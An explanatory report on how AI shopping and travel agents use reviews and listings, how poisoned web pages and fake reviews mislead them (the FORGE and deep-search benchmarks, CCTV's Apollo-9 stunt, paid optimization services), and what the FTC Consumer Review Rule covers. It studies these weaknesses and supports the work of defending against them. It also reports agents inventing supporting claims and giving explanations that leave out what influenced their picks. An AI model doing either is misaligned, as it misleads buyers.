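# Fake-review bans, platform liability and the data that AI shopping and travel agents rely on

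## What do shopping and travel agents read, and who supplies it?

An AI shopping or travel agent is a system, built on a language model, that searches, compares, recommends or buys on a person's behalf. ChatGPT and AI Mode, the conversational form of Google's search engine, can do this for products and hotels. Amazon has an agent inside its own store. All of these systems depend on what other people have written, chiefly customers' reviews and sellers' descriptions and prices, and some of that material is false. The Consumer Review Rule, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule against fake and suppressed reviews, took effect in October 2024. Whether that rule or a stronger one could keep false material out of agents' data depends on who handles the data before it reaches the buyer.

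So far people use agents for advice much more than for buying. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle a transaction. It also described a trial in which the payments company Visa told 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. AI assistants account for less than 1% of traffic to retailers' sites, according to a Bain analysis that Wahba cites.

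### One request, followed through

Suppose a user asks an agent to "find a quiet hotel in Lisbon under $200". The data behind the answer starts with a reviewer, an earlier guest who stayed at one of the hotels and wrote about it. The hotel is the merchant, which sets the price and writes the room description. A review platform such as Tripadvisor or Booking.com collects guests' reviews, decides which to publish and displays them.

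If an agent then uses those reviews, the platform is also a data supplier. A data supplier is any firm whose reviews, ratings, prices or product descriptions an agent uses, whether the firm licenses them, sends them as a feed or publishes them on a site that the agent reads. The agent operator is the firm that offers the agent to the public and decides what it reads. The user is last in this chain and sees less of it than the others do.

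The two parts of the request call for different kinds of data. "Under $200" needs a price and a free room on particular dates, which a booking system keeps in structured records. The hotel may promise "quiet", but only guests can confirm it, so the model has to infer it from what they wrote. Booking.com combined both kinds of data in its AI Trip Planner. In OpenAI's account of the project, a Booking.com employee explains that the company had spent years refining its data on prices, availability and cancellation policies, and could now add user reviews and generate suggestions from both. Travelers will usually discover a wrong price at checkout, but they may not discover that a report of quiet was false until their first night.

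Shopping and travel agents return much less text than they read. Google's AI Mode, for example, returns a visual list of hotels with guest reviews and key factors to compare, according to *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* (Byers, 2026). Someone scrolling through a hotel's full page of reviews might notice that a dozen of them arrived in the same week and share a turn of phrase. A person reading an agent's summary has to go back to the source to see that pattern, which means doing the scrolling they used the agent to avoid.

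### Four routes into the agent

**Open web search.** The operator's software runs a search, opens the pages it finds and passes their text to the model. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) presented a model trained to read product pages on public retail sites, cite them and avoid "low-quality or spammy sites". ChatGPT's standard shopping results also use the open web. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, the model summarizes reviews from public websites, and OpenAI does not verify those reviews or ratings. The sites that publish the reviews need not have any agreement with OpenAI.

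**Licensed review data.** Some operators pay or otherwise contract for a platform's reviews. Yelp, a US site for reviews of local businesses, agreed in July 2026 to license its reviews, ratings and photos to OpenAI. ChatGPT shows them with Yelp's name and links, but OpenAI controls the design, as Yelp's chief executive told Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (2026). The companies did not disclose the financial terms. Yelp can still make similar deals with other AI firms, and it already supplies Apple Maps. A fake review that Yelp misses can therefore appear in many services at once. Travel platforms have similar partnerships. Tripadvisor's *How AI Is Changing the Way We Plan Travel* (2026) promotes trip planning with its data on Alexa+, Amazon's general assistant.

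**Merchant feeds.** A merchant can also send its data directly to the operator. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* for ChatGPT calls for one row per item, with nine basic required fields that the seller fills in, including the title, description, price and stock status. OpenAI asks for a factual description but warns that its format guidance doesn't guarantee that the system will reject every invalid value. If a seller leaves the condition field blank, ChatGPT may treat the item as new. Merchants can optionally include reviews, so the business being reviewed may supply the reviews. Merchants that use Shopify's online shop software don't need to do anything, because Shopify's catalog already supplies their product data to ChatGPT.

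Hotel prices change too often for periodic file uploads to stay accurate, so travel firms increasingly answer live requests. They often do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an assistant query another company's system for information such as tonight's available rooms. The Hotel Blueprint's *AI and Hotel Distribution in 2026* (2026) lists Booking.com and Expedia among the firms with apps inside ChatGPT at the start of the year. The hotel group Accor followed in January with an app that shows its rates, room types and amenities and sends guests to Accor's own platform to book.

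A retailer or booking site can point an agent at reviews it collected itself. Amazon says its in-house assistant, renamed from Rufus to Alexa for Shopping on 13 May 2026, draws on the product catalog, customer reviews, community questions and answers, and information from across the web. Booking.com's AI Trip Planner is the equivalent for hotels. Booking.com has since added Lola, an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*).

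A single answer can mix these routes, and the user may not know which ones were used. Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026) describes a small test in the summer of 2026, in which journalists connected the Booking.com, Expedia and Viator apps to ChatGPT and asked for travel help. ChatGPT at first replied that it could not use the apps, although each of them worked after further prompting. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, used its connected travel apps with little difficulty. These products change quickly, but the test shows that a user who has connected Booking.com cannot assume that the Lisbon prices on the screen came from there.

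### How the data goes wrong

The crudest kind of bad data is a review invented by someone who never stayed at the hotel or used the product. Paid and insider reviews are less clear-cut, since a guest who takes a discount in return for five stars may really have stayed there. Tripadvisor (2025) reported stopping 2.7 million fraudulent reviews in 2024. Of these, 54% were "review boosting", in which owners, employees or others with ties to a business post praise for it. The company also linked 360,000 of the reviews it removed to schemes that reward a business's own staff for favorable reviews, and it sent warnings to about 9,000 businesses over incentives. These figures cover only what Tripadvisor caught and don't indicate how much it missed.

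When a merchant or platform suppresses bad reviews, the overall impression can be false even though every review on the page is genuine. If the Lisbon hotel's website shows forty positive reviews but leaves out eight complaints about the nightclub next door, an agent that reads the page will find no false statements, and could discover the omission only by checking another source.

Sometimes the product page itself is false. The UK consumer organization Which? followed the case of a man named Philip, who sent Booking.com a copy of his passport to prove that he owned a property listed on the site. Booking.com removed the fraudulent listing more than four months after the first report, and only once Which? intervened. Until then, any AI agent with access to Booking.com's listings could have offered the property as genuine.

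Prices can become inaccurate without anybody lying. OpenAI acknowledges that a merchant's changes to prices or shipping terms may take a while to reach ChatGPT, and it tells users to confirm the final price, including taxes and fees, with the merchant. A Lisbon room shown at $190 may cost more than $200.

Bad data and a model's own mistakes are different problems, but users may be unable to tell them apart. Which? (2026) compared the AI summaries at the top of Tripadvisor's hotel pages with the guest reviews underneath. The summary for the Riu Palace Santa Maria in Cape Verde called its cleanliness "spotless", while the reviews contained 102 mentions of food poisoning when Which? checked in March. Tripadvisor's trip-planning chatbot, Ollie, told the investigators that food poisoning there was "quite unlikely". Tripadvisor rejected the premise of the investigation, saying that its summaries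 are not meant to replace individual reviews and that users can click through to them. But it said it was looking into cases where the chatbot's reviews "did not match the intended property", which would mean that Ollie had sometimes used reviews of the wrong hotel.

Deleting every fake review on Tripadvisor would not have corrected that summary, because the warnings it omitted were already on the page. The fix had to come from the firm that ran the model. Google's overview of the same hotel mentioned a "potential for illness", which suggests the omission was avoidable, although Google may have used different reviews.

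The model writes some outputs itself but may base them on reviews. For example, ChatGPT gives products labels such as "Budget-friendly", which OpenAI explains might mean only that reviewers often mention good value. Fake reviews could therefore lead the model to write such a label.

### Who could fix it, and who pays

Suppose the manager of the Lisbon hotel wrote a dozen of the reviews that praise how quiet it is. The review platform is best placed to find out, because it holds the accounts behind the reviews, and it can delete the fake ones. An agent operator that reads the public page sees only the text. It can ignore the site or give it less weight, but the reviews stay up for other agents to read. The firm that could have removed the fake reviews is often not the firm whose agent repeated them, and neither bears the loss of the guest who pays for the room and can't sleep.

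There are exceptions. When Amazon's assistant reads Amazon's own reviews, the same firm is responsible for the agent and can delete fake reviews. A platform may also cover some of the damage, as Booking.com did when it relocated the customers who had booked the fraudulent property. A firm whose agent keeps disappointing users will presumably lose some of them, provided they can trace the problem to the agent, though after a night in a noisy hotel they may just blame the hotel.

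In the Lisbon case, blaming the hotel would be fair but might not produce a refund. *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026) describes a June 2026 conference panel at which one speaker expected shoppers to take up an agent's mistakes with the merchant, regardless of the terms and conditions. His example was an unwanted blazer from Gap, a chain that wants to keep its regular customers. A hotel manager who uses fake reviews to attract one-time visitors has much less to lose by refusing a refund.

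Mistakes matter more when an agent buys as well as recommends, because a recommendation leaves the user time to check, at least in principle. Since late August 2026, users in the US have been able to book hotels inside Google's AI Mode, where they choose a room, review the cancellation policy and pay with Google Pay. Byers notes that the hotel or booking platform is the merchant of record, meaning the seller that takes the payment, and that it handles customer service. Amazon lets Prime members tell its assistant to buy an item once the price falls to a level they choose, with 24 hours to cancel for free. OpenAI had retreated from its Instant Checkout feature by the time of the June panel, but in November it announced a "Wallet" that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets, according to Wahba.

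Liability for a bad purchase is unsettled. Another speaker on the panel that Kahn reported called it "wide open" and said that companies were negotiating it among themselves. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that an agent can probably bind its user to a contract under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 US states have adopted. The user may be able to get out of the contract if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. Operators therefore add confirmation prompts, along with contract terms that disclaim responsibility for the transaction. A prompt lets the user catch the wrong dates or city, but it is little help against a fake review that calls a noisy hotel quiet, because the user is relying on the same false report as the agent.

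## How easily do false reviews and product pages mislead an agent?

False pages on the open web often mislead agents that read them. In a test of twelve models, altering three of the ten pages a model read made an invented brand appear in 43% of the answers. Star ratings and review counts, which fake reviews change, also strongly affect agents' choices. Researchers have mostly measured that effect by changing the numbers in mock shops, where nobody had to get a fake review past a platform's checks.

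### Invented brands in real search results

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) tested the twelve models with FORGE (Fake Online Recommendations in Generative Environments). They wrote a shopper's question for each of 225 real products in 15 categories, from phones to restaurants. For each question, they saved ten pages from a web search so that every model would read the same text. They then replaced the name of the most prominent brand on a page with an invented one. A page that had praised a real phone now praised the "Lange phone", while its web address and the rest of its wording stayed the same. A model counted as fooled on a question if the invented brand appeared in its answer.

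In the main test, Luo and Chen altered the top three pages. The share of products on which a model was fooled ranged from 13.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral, an open model from the French company Mistral. Larger models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 failed on 47.6% of products. Of the fooled answers, 99% included the invented brand in their numbered list of recommendations, and 57% put it first. In 275 trials with the original pages, no invented brand appeared.

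A single altered page could also fool a model if it was the first result. When Luo and Chen tested this on six open models, the page fooled them 2% to 27% of the time. In any lower position, the same page had almost no effect (1% to 4%). The single-page test used only digital products, which are the hardest to fake, so the 27% is not directly comparable with the 73.8%. On those products, the two weakest models were fooled roughly 58% and 64% of the time when three pages were altered.

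The first result therefore matters a great deal, and in FORGE's searches 52% of the top results were forum threads, question-and-answer pages, blogs and similar sites, where any account holder can post without an editor's approval. Those searches were in Chinese, and the share may differ elsewhere. The models' weakness seems to carry over to English, however. When Luo and Chen repeated the test in English, with US search results for smartphones, skincare and San Francisco restaurants, eight of the twelve models came within ten percentage points of their rates in the Chinese test.

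### Why unfamiliar products fare worse

The fooled rate averaged 81.7% for restaurants and 60% for dietary supplements, but only 22.8% for phones and PCs. A model can draw on both what it learned about a product in training and what the retrieved pages say. It learned a lot about the main phone brands, so an unknown name has to compete with them. It learned much less about restaurants in Shenzhen, the Chinese city used in the test, so it has less information to compare with the page.

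Luo and Chen checked this explanation by asking the six open models to name brands without giving them any pages. For each pair of models, they measured overlap as the number of brands both named divided by the number either named. Categories with more overlap had lower fooled rates, with a correlation of −0.65. Overlap is an indirect measure of knowledge, and restaurants differ from phones in other ways too, but the result fits the explanation.

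Hospitality had a fooled rate of 31.7%, below the overall average, with individual models between 13.3% and 60%. That is mildly reassuring for AI travel agents, but the category had only 15 products, so one product moves a model's score by almost seven points. If well-known hotel chain names helped the models, the fooled rate for small guesthouses may be closer to the rate for restaurants.

### Does reasoning help?

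In FORGE, reasoning in writing before answering made models more likely to be fooled by a brand that no one has heard of. With the same products and pages, turning reasoning off cut the fooled rate by 18 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 9 points for GLM-4.6V-Flash.

Luo and Chen's explanation is that a model that deliberates over bad evidence tends to convince itself that the evidence is true. Some answers also added supporting claims that were not in the altered pages. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended an invented brand of screen protector, using phrases such as "frequently recommended in V2EX-style technical communities" (V2EX is a Chinese technology forum). However, when a model noticed the invented brand and rejected it, its reasoning was about six times as long as when it was fooled.

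*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, found the opposite effect when it tested reasoning on two newer models in September. Turning reasoning on lowered the fooled rate from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi-K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. This may be because these agents could run another search, while a FORGE model could only reason about the ten pages it had. The newer models may also reason better. Neither study shows which explanation is right, so the FORGE results are not enough to conclude that reasoning makes agents easier to fool.

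### Agents that search for themselves

Bi and colleagues tested "deep-search" agents, which run several searches and decide which results to open. Testing these agents is closer to testing a shopping agent than handing a model ten pages would be. The researchers built a closed copy of part of the web, with 72,039 real pages, then made poisoned versions by adding 770 false pages. The clean and poisoned versions share the same real pages and questions, so any invented brand in an answer must come from the added pages.

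The experiment used three poisoned versions, each promoting the same invented brands with the same false claims. In the crudest version, a page just asserts the claim. The second puts it in something like a buying guide or a ranking. The third, the most elaborate, adds ratings, certifications and user feedback that seem to confirm it. Ten agents answered 120 questions in each version, with up to ten rounds of searching and reading per question.

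Agents that had seen an invented brand endorsed it in 27% to 69% of cases, depending on the agent and the version of the test. The average across agents rose from 43% when claims about the brand were only asserted to 51% when they also appeared to be confirmed. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 29.7% to 51.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol from 33.3% to 46.8%, while Kimi-K3 hardly changed. AI companies have since released newer models, so these rates may already be out of date, but models released after those in FORGE still had the weakness.

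The false confirmation worked because the agents rarely checked it. Under ordinary instructions, they looked for and found independent evidence about the invented brand in only about 2% of the cases where they had seen it. Bi and colleagues also used another model to score, from 0 to 2, how well each agent recognized bad evidence. The average fell from 1.02 for bare assertions to 0.33 for the most elaborate version. The agents mostly counted several favorable pages as agreement, without considering whether they all came from the same source.

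Agents that searched and opened pages themselves endorsed fewer invented brands than the same models did when given the top results in one batch, though only two models were tested both ways. The agents were only slightly better, if at all, at recognizing why the evidence was bad.

### Apollo-9, the wristband that did not exist

Both benchmarks cite a March 2026 investigation by China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster. The investigation, part of CCTV's annual program exposing companies that mistreat consumers, covered firms that use generative engine optimization (GEO) to spread false information. GEO means writing or altering web content so that AI systems will retrieve and recommend it. It can be harmless, as when a seller makes a product description clearer.

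*3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, CCTV's own account reprinted by the news site Huanqiu, describes how an industry insider invented a fitness-tracking wristband, the Apollo-9, with absurd features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". Commercial software wrote promotional articles about it, and he posted two. Two hours later he asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9 by name. Relying on an article from that morning, it repeated the invented features and called the wristband suitable for older people and health enthusiasts.

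That first result is less alarming than it sounds, because no real shopper would ask about a nonexistent product by name. The more serious test came after he had published eleven articles over three days, eight posing as expert reviews, two as industry rankings and one as a user's review. When he then asked for a smart health wristband without naming a brand, two chatbots recommended the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists. Some reports shortened the timeline, including Cheng (2026), who wrote in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that the two models recommended the wristband "within hours".

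CCTV did not name the chatbots or disclose how many others failed to recommend the wristband, so the case provides no success rate. ByteDance said its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected by such systems. Alibaba said the core reasoning of its Qwen model was unaffected, which leaves open whether Qwen would have repeated a false article it retrieved. According to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), chatbots were still recommending the Apollo-9 to some users a day after the broadcast, although most later corrected themselves.

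The demonstration was staged, and China Media Project (2026), which studies Chinese media, describes it as part of a wider state campaign against "AI poisoning" that also serves political control. But real businesses buy these services. China Media Project gives prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months, and one provider told CCTV it had served more than 200 clients. The Star describes a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month package. During those six months, it appeared at the top when users asked AI assistants for boiler brands.

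The exposure doesn't seem to have ended the trade. In June, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found providers selling similar services under blander names, such as "source management". A GEO specialist told the paper that many buyers were small or new brands, and that sellers of health products and cosmetics were especially keen to buy. FORGE's fooled rates were also high for supplements and skincare. If that pattern holds in real searches, agents are easiest to manipulate in some of the markets where businesses most want to do so. By August, Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) had warned of the same tactics in investment advice.

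Chatbots outside China have a similar weakness. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a technology journalist who published a page on his own site in February 2026 naming himself the best hot-dog eater in his profession. Within about a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claim as fact. Presumably they had no competing information on the subject, so this is an extreme version of the unfamiliar restaurant example.

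### What fake reviews change on a review platform

A ban on fake reviews would apply to little of this. Only one of the eleven Apollo-9 articles posed as a customer's review, and the articles appeared on accounts that the insider controlled. The altered FORGE pages included forum posts and blogs. A fake review on Tripadvisor or Amazon, by contrast, appears among genuine reviews of something that usually exists, and it changes the average rating and the number of reviews as well as the text. Several experiments have measured how much those numbers influence agents.

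In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store that shows an agent eight products at once. They randomly varied each product's price, rating, number of reviews and position on the page, and recorded which product the agent put in its cart. They fitted a standard statistical model of choice, in which each feature raises or lowers a product's appeal and the agent is most likely to choose the most appealing product. The table gives the model's estimates for a product that starts with a 10% chance of being chosen. The last two columns show how much more the seller could charge without losing sales.

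| Agent's model | Chance after +0.1 stars | Price rise that +0.1 stars offsets | Price rise that twice as many reviews offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4% | about a third | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.3% | 67% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.0% | about a quarter | 17% |

A few fake reviews can raise a hotel's rating by a tenth of a star. Suppose the Lisbon hotel has 72 genuine reviews averaging 4.3 stars, and the manager adds a dozen five-star ones. If the platform displays a simple average, the rating rises to 4.4. A hotel with 720 genuine reviews and the same average would need 120 fakes for the same gain. By this arithmetic, fake reviews should most help businesses with few genuine ones, although platforms can weight reviews differently or catch the fakes first.

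Agents do not always choose the higher-rated product. In a simpler test by Allouah and colleagues, one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives, but Claude Sonnet 4 still chose a different one 28.7% of the time. The models in this study date from 2025, and an update to Gemini during the research changed which products it preferred. The finding that agents favor higher ratings is more reliable than any figure in the table.

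Guest ratings also affect which hotels AI models choose. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked twelve models to choose among five invented hotels whose details varied at random. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points, about as much as a high price lowered it. A large number of reviews added 8.3 points, while management replies to reviews made no detectable difference. Most of the models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were old by the time of publication, and the models chose from a prepared list without searching for hotels.

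When Baig and colleagues prompted the models to explain their choices, the explanations only partly matched what had influenced those choices. Review counts had an effect, but the explanations tended to omit them. A traveler who reads the explanation may therefore not learn that the number of reviews, which fakes can inflate, affected the choice.

People rely on ratings too, so agents add a new problem only if they are more easily swayed than people. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compared 17 models with 30 people, each of whom made 50 choices between pairs of products. The agents reacted much more strongly than the people to ratings, prices and persuasive messages. The human sample was small, and the study tested ordinary shopping cues rather than fraudulent ones. Still, the results suggest that the same inflated rating could shift more sales when agents choose.

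These experiments leave out the reviews' text. Allouah and colleagues' agents saw ratings and review counts, and Baig and colleagues' agents saw short hotel cards. Neither study measured how an agent responds to false reviews mixed in with a real hotel's genuine ones. In FORGE, Luo and Chen also tried adding a promotional paragraph to a page while leaving its mentions of real brands unchanged, which is a little like posting a fake review among honest ones. On average, this fooled models less than replacing the brand name or writing a whole false page. Genuine reviews may therefore offer some protection, at least where there are enough of them.

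### Claims in the merchant's own listing

A merchant can claim popularity without using reviews by putting the claim in the product description, which many agents receive directly from the merchant. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the value of a one-sentence claim of this kind. They showed a model two matched products, added the sentence to one description and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They took the price difference at that point as the sentence's value.

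For GPT-4o, calling headphones a best-selling model "chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a price about 13% higher. Claiming 100,000 customers and first place offset 21%. A claim of 1,000 customers offset little more than 1%, and "Only a few left in stock" had almost no effect. The researchers did not tell the models whether the claims were true, and in a real listing a merchant could enter the larger number as easily as the smaller one.

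The effect varied widely between models. The 10,000-customer sentence was worth 13.4% on Llama-3.3-70B but only 1.8% on Claude Sonnet. Part of the gap reflects how sensitive each model is to price, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models by how easily they are misled. Buecheler and colleagues tested only headphones and coffee machines, and they caution that their results may not apply to travel.

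A merchant can also gain sales by rewriting a product description honestly. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model edit descriptions without inventing any features. Three-quarters of the edits had no clear effect, but a few raised a product's share of purchases by more than 20 percentage points. A shift in an agent's choices is therefore not enough to show that the data is false.

### From a bad recommendation to a loss

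None of these experiments measures what real buyers lose. That loss depends on how often agents encounter false material, how often they then recommend the product, how often the user buys it, and how much worse off the user is than with their next choice. FORGE and the deep-search benchmark measure only how often agents recommend the product after encountering false material. Luo and Chen put the altered pages directly into the top results, whereas a real manipulator would first have to get them there. Bi and colleagues' agents had to find the false pages, but the researchers had planted those pages in the web that the agents searched.

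The missing figures could greatly change the conclusion. Suppose an agent recommends a falsely promoted product half the time it encounters one, and one user in ten buys what the agent recommends. If false material turns up in one request in 100, one request in 2,000 ends in a bad purchase. If it turns up in one request in five, one request in 100 does. The prices that GEO firms charge suggest that their clients expect some return, but they don't show how often the work succeeds.

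The size of each loss is just as uncertain. Nobody could have bought an Apollo-9, because CCTV had none to sell. The Qingdao boiler manufacturer presumably sells real boilers. A buyer who follows the agent's advice may get one nearly as good as the best alternative or a much worse one, and an honest competitor also loses a sale.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) shows one way to put a value on such mistakes. In this simulated market, agents acting for customers deal with agents acting for restaurants and contractors, and fake credentials are among the tactics the researchers set out to test. A customer's gain from a purchase is

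gain = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items the customer wants. A customer who pays an average price of $20 for the right meal therefore gains $20, and one who pays the same at a restaurant that lacks the outdoor seating they asked for loses $20. Real disappointments are seldom so absolute. The guest in the noisy Lisbon hotel still has a bed, and may get some money back.

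A better estimate would have to link agents' recommendations to later returns, refunds and complaints, and compare these outcomes with those of purchases people made without an agent. The agents' operators have the recommendation records, and merchants and payment companies have most of the other data.

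## What does the US rule forbid, and does it make platforms liable?

The Consumer Review Rule forbids businesses to write, sell or buy fake reviews, to pay for praise, and to hide bad reviews while implying that they show every review. It does not make a review platform liable for fake reviews that other people post. If the manager of the Lisbon hotel wrote a dozen reviews praising its quiet rooms, the manager would break the rule, but Tripadvisor would not break it by displaying them. Whether the FTC could pursue a hotel in Portugal is a separate question.

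The rule uses "disseminate" only for testimonials, which are advertising messages, and only when they promote the firm's own business or something it sells. The FTC attached the rule's text to its *Warning Letter* (2025), a form letter to companies it suspected of violations, but the letter's own summary is broader. It lists "disseminating them" among the things a business may not do with fake reviews and testimonials, which may encourage the common belief that a platform breaks the rule by publishing a fake review.

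### Why the FTC wrote a rule

Fake reviews were already illegal before the rule. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC had long used it against review fraud. In January 2022 it accused the online clothing retailer Fashion Nova of hiding reviews below four stars while presenting the rest as the views of all customers who had submitted reviews. Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million, according to the FTC (2022).

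Section 5 was weak because violators often had to pay little. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's usual way of winning refunds for consumers in federal court. When it announced the rule in August 2024, the FTC cited that decision and argued that suing case by case, without fines, might not deter even clear deception. A trade regulation rule specifies prohibited practices in advance, which allows the FTC to ask a court to fine a company that knowingly engages in one of them.

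The rule took almost two years to make. The FTC published a list of eight suspect practices in November 2022 and a draft text in July 2023, which drew 100 comments. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association of media, advertising and technology companies, argued at a hearing that compliance could be expensive, particularly if businesses were liable for what they "should have known". It surveyed its members to support this argument, but only 18 replied to one survey and 19 to another. The presiding judge could not tell from so few replies whether the costs would be minimal. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) kept the phrase "should have known", and all five commissioners voted for it.

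In January 2024, the FTC dropped one ban from the draft rule that would have been useful for shopping agents. It would have forbidden sellers to reuse reviews of one product for a "substantially different" one, though a new color, size, count or flavor would not have counted as a substantial difference. Section 465.3 of the rule, where the ban would have been, is now blank. If a seller replaces a well-reviewed toaster with a kettle on the same product page, an agent may credit the kettle with the toaster's 4.6 stars. The FTC would probably have to rely on Section 5 to challenge the seller.

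### The prohibitions

The table sets out the rule, Part 465 of Title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An "insider" here is an officer, manager, employee or agent of the business. "Agent" has its ordinary legal meaning and covers people such as a public relations firm's staff.

| Section | Forbidden conduct | Who can break it | What they must have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 465.2(a) | Writing, creating or selling a fake review or testimonial | Any business | No requirement stated |
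| 465.2(b) | Buying a fake review, or spreading a fake testimonial, about the firm or its products | Any business | Knew or should have known it was fake |
| 465.2(c) | Getting a fake review from insiders or their close relatives for another firm's site | Any business | Knew or should have known it was fake |
| 465.4 | Paying for reviews that express a given sentiment | Any business | No requirement stated |
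| 465.5(a) | Reviewing one's own company without disclosing the connection | Officers and managers | No requirement stated |
| 465.5(b) | Spreading an insider's testimonial without disclosing the connection | Any business | Knew or should have known of the connection |
| 465.5(c) | Asking staff or relatives for reviews that then appear without disclosure | Officers and managers | Liable if they discouraged disclosure, gave no instruction to disclose, or knew or should have known it was missing and did nothing |
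| 465.6 | Passing off a review site the firm controls as independent | Any business | No requirement stated |
| 465.7(a) | Using threats, intimidation or false public accusations to stop or remove a review | Anyone | For accusations, knew they were false or was reckless about it |
| 465.7(b) | Hiding negative reviews of products the firm sells while implying that it shows most or all reviews | Any business | No requirement stated |
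| 465.8 | Selling, distributing or buying fake followers, likes or views for commercial use | Anyone | Knew or should have known they were fake |

A "business" is any person or firm that sells products or services, including review brokers, advertising agencies and platforms. Ordinary consumers are not liable for reviews they write, even if they were paid for them.

### Fake, paid and insider reviews

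Under section 465.2, a review is fake if the reviewer doesn't exist, never used the product, or misrepresents their experience with it. In a set of answers for businesses, FTC staff distinguish misrepresenting an experience from giving an insincere opinion, which the rule does not cover. A guest who lay awake until four but writes that she slept soundly has misrepresented her experience. If she calls the lobby charming when she found it dull, she has misstated only her opinion. Calling a hotel quiet is mostly a report of experience, so the rule covers the falsehood that would hurt the Lisbon traveler.

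The rule also covers reviews that AI writes in the name of nonexistent customers, an example the FTC used when it announced the rule. A hotel manager who posts invented reviews is liable whatever software wrote them. It is less clear how far the FTC will go against companies that supply the writing tools. In 2024, before the rule took effect, it accused Rytr of marketing an AI tool designed to generate consumer reviews. The case ended in a settlement, but the FTC later reopened it and vacated the order on its own initiative, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) called "an exceptionally rare move".

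Section 465.4 also covers reviews by genuine customers. Offering a discount in return for a five-star review is a violation even if the reviewer liked the product, according to the law firm KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). The condition can be implicit, as in FTC staff's example of a business that offers a $5 coupon in exchange for a response to "Tell us how much you loved your visit". Disclosing the payment in the review does not make it legal, because the payment still depends on praise.

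The same section may also cover the staff reward schemes that Tripadvisor uncovered. In its warning letter, the FTC gave the example of a company that pays employees to obtain five-star reviews from friends and family. A hotel that pays its receptionists a bonus for each five-star review from a guest does something similar. The rule's wording covers compensation in exchange for reviews "expressing a particular sentiment" and doesn't require the payment to go to the reviewer.

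However, the rule allows a business to reward customers for reviews if the reward doesn't depend on the review's content. The Lisbon hotel could offer every guest 10% off their next stay for writing a review, and could expect most of the reviews to be positive. Failing to disclose the discount might violate Section 5, but not section 465.4.

For insiders, the rule mostly requires disclosure, which can be as simple as calling a product "my company's" in the first line of a review. Disclosure doesn't help someone who looks only at the average rating, and FTC staff warn that disclosed insider reviews could still violate Section 5 if they materially raise that average. The problem is worse for an agent that receives only a rating and a review count, like those in Allouah and colleagues' mock store, because it never receives the disclosure.

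### Fake review sites and fake followers

Section 465.6 is the part of the rule closest to generative engine optimization. It forbids a business to present a website or organization it controls as a source of independent opinions on products like its own, even if no reader has posted a review. The FTC's model case, from 2017, involved trampoline sellers who presented their own sites as sources of unbiased trampoline ratings. A US boiler maker would presumably break this section if it published a "top ten boilers" page under an invented institute's name and ranked its own boiler first.

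Section 465.6 fits poorly when the manufacturer hires a GEO firm to write the page. The section covers sites whose owner's products are among those reviewed, and a GEO firm that publishes the ranking on its own site sells promotion, not boilers. If the article goes on someone else's blog, perhaps neither company controls the site. The FTC could try other provisions. An article in which an invented customer praises the boiler could be a fake testimonial, so the firm that wrote it could be liable under section 465.2(a). A false ranking with no invented customer would more likely fall under Section 5.

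Section 465.8 covers fake followers, views, likes and similar numbers. A consumer organization asked the FTC to include engagement data that the public never sees but that can raise an account's ranking by an algorithm. The FTC declined and limited the section to numbers that people use to judge influence. An AI agent could use such hidden data to decide which pages to open or trust, but the section would not apply to someone who faked it.

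### Which posts count as consumer reviews

The rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation that a real or purported consumer submits to a site and that appears in a place "dedicated in whole or in part" to such evaluations. The review section of a retailer's product page qualifies as such a place, however small a part of the site it is. A star rating without text counts as a review. Yelp argued during the rulemaking that bare ratings were virtually useless to other consumers and asked the FTC to treat them separately. The FTC refused because consumers rely on them. The experiments with mock shops and hotels suggest that AI agents rely on them too.

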